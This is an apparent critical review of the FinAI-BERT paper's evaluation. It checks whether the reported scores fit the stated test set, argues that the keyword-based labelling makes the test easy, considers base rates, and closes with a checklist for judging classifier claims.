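Zafar (2025), in *FinAI-BERT*, fine-tuned BERT to recognise sentences about artificial intelligence in US banks' annual reports. The data consist of 1,586 sentences, half of them about AI. Zafar held out 20% for testing (318 sentences, 159 of each kind). He reports that the model outperformed four baselines trained on TF-IDF features and made no errors on the test set.

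The reported scores are rounded to two decimals, but with so few sentences they nearly determine the number of errors. Logistic regression has a recall of 0.97, so it missed four or five of the 159 AI sentences. Its precision of 0.99 implies one or two false alarms. The same reasoning gives the other rows, assuming that the baselines had a test set of the same size:

| Model | F1, AI sentences | Errors in 318 sentences |
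|---|---|---|
| FinAI-BERT | 1.00 | 0 or 2 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 2 to 4 |
| Logistic regression | 0.98 | 5 to 7 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | 5 to 7 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.91 | 28 or 29 |

FinAI-BERT's scores imply two different error counts. Its accuracy of 99.37% corresponds to 316 correct answers out of 318, or two errors. But its precision and recall of 1.00 imply none, because even one missed sentence would lower recall to 158/159, which rounds to 0.99.

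Two other results in the paper suggest a second evaluation. Zafar writes that the model correctly classified all 231 non-AI sentences and all 159 AI sentences, a total of 390 sentences rather than 318. He also reports a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer, of 0.0000. At a threshold of 0.5, two errors would each add at least 0.25 to the sum of squared differences, so the Brier score over 318 sentences would be at least 0.0016. The perfect results may therefore come from a different set of sentences than the accuracy does. A perfect score would be much less impressive if that set included any training sentences, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell whether it did.

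*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) develops this kind of check into a general method. In the method's simplest form, a program tries every possible pair of true positive and true negative counts, looking for one that produces all the reported scores. For Zafar's test set there are 160 × 160 = 25,600 pairs, and none of them fits. Such a result proves that the scores or the description of the experiment contain an error, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be a typing mistake. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes free software that runs these checks.

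If FinAI-BERT made two errors, it could be tied with the random forest, and McNemar's test against logistic regression would give a p-value of at least 0.06. If it made none, it would be ahead of the random forest by at most four sentences, with a p-value of at least 0.125, and its lead over logistic regression would be significant only if logistic regression made six or seven errors. A different set of 318 sentences could easily change the order of the top four models.

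### A test built from keywords

Almost every model did well because of how Zafar chose the sentences. He labelled a sentence as AI-related if it contained a term from a list, such as "machine learning" or "generative AI", and then removed false matches by hand. For the second class, he drew a random sample of the other sentences. A model therefore only has to learn which terms were on the list. This suits a random forest, which can often identify the class by testing for a few words.

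The obvious missing baseline is the keyword list itself. Every AI sentence in the data contains a listed term, so the list would have 100% recall by construction. If none of the non-AI sentences contains a listed term, its precision would also be 100%.

Zafar's claim that keyword systems often miss variations in phrasing may be true, but this test set can't show it, because all of its AI sentences were selected by keyword. He also reports that terms such as "machine learning" and "AI-powered" had the most influence on the model's predictions, and takes this as evidence that the model relies on meaning, but a model that had only memorised the keyword list would give the same result.

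Zafar later built a similar classifier for central-bank speeches with two colleagues. *CentralBank-AI-Classifier*, its documentation page (username bilalzafar), reports that the model agreed with the keyword search on 98.9% of the sentences the search had found. The keywords may have been just as reliable for bank reports. The later project improved on the earlier test design by keeping all sentences from the same speech on one side of the split. The page reports an F1 of 0.981 on 320 test sentences.

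Zafar also tested FinAI-BERT on sentences from each year between 2015 and 2023 and found F1 scores at or near 1.00. But the training data covered the same years, so the test doesn't show how the model would do on later reports, which may use new terms. He doesn't state whether the yearly samples excluded the training sentences.

Half of Zafar's test sentences are about AI, but such sentences are rare in real reports. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) searched about 22.9 million sentences in filings by large US companies and found 26,420 matches for AI terms, or about one in 870. At that rate, a classifier that found every AI sentence and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the others would find about 1,150 AI sentences in a million and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Its precision would be 0.19 and its F1 0.32. Zafar's test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, since even a model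 with no false alarms on 159 sentences could have a true rate of almost 2%.

A keyword search would remove most of those false alarms before any model ran. Interpreting the remaining sentences is harder. Karasan wanted to know whether a company was already using AI or only discussing it, and estimated that 13% of the AI passages from 2023 to 2025 described actual use. A keyword search can't distinguish "we use machine learning to route requests" from "we plan to use machine learning to route requests", so a transformer might have a real advantage on that task.

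Zafar's evidence supports only the claim that a fine-tuned BERT made at most two errors on a balanced set of 318 sentences selected with the help of keywords. The test was too small and too easy to show that BERT is better than a random forest.

### Questions to ask of any such claim

1. How many test texts separate the two models? Multiplying each model's error rate by the size of the test set gives a quick answer.
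2. Can the reported scores all come from a test set of the stated size?
3. Which F1 is it, and does it match the reported precision and recall?
4. Does the confidence interval contain the gap in the results table, and does the test account for overlapping folds?
5. Does the lead come from fewer missed positives or fewer false alarms, and which matters more to the user?
6. Did the researchers include a linear model on TF-IDF features and tune it as carefully as the transformer?
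7. Does the lead hold for other transformers and other seeds?
8. How did the researchers choose and label the texts, and how well would that selection rule, or text length alone, score?
9. What would precision be if the classes were as unequal as they are in real use?
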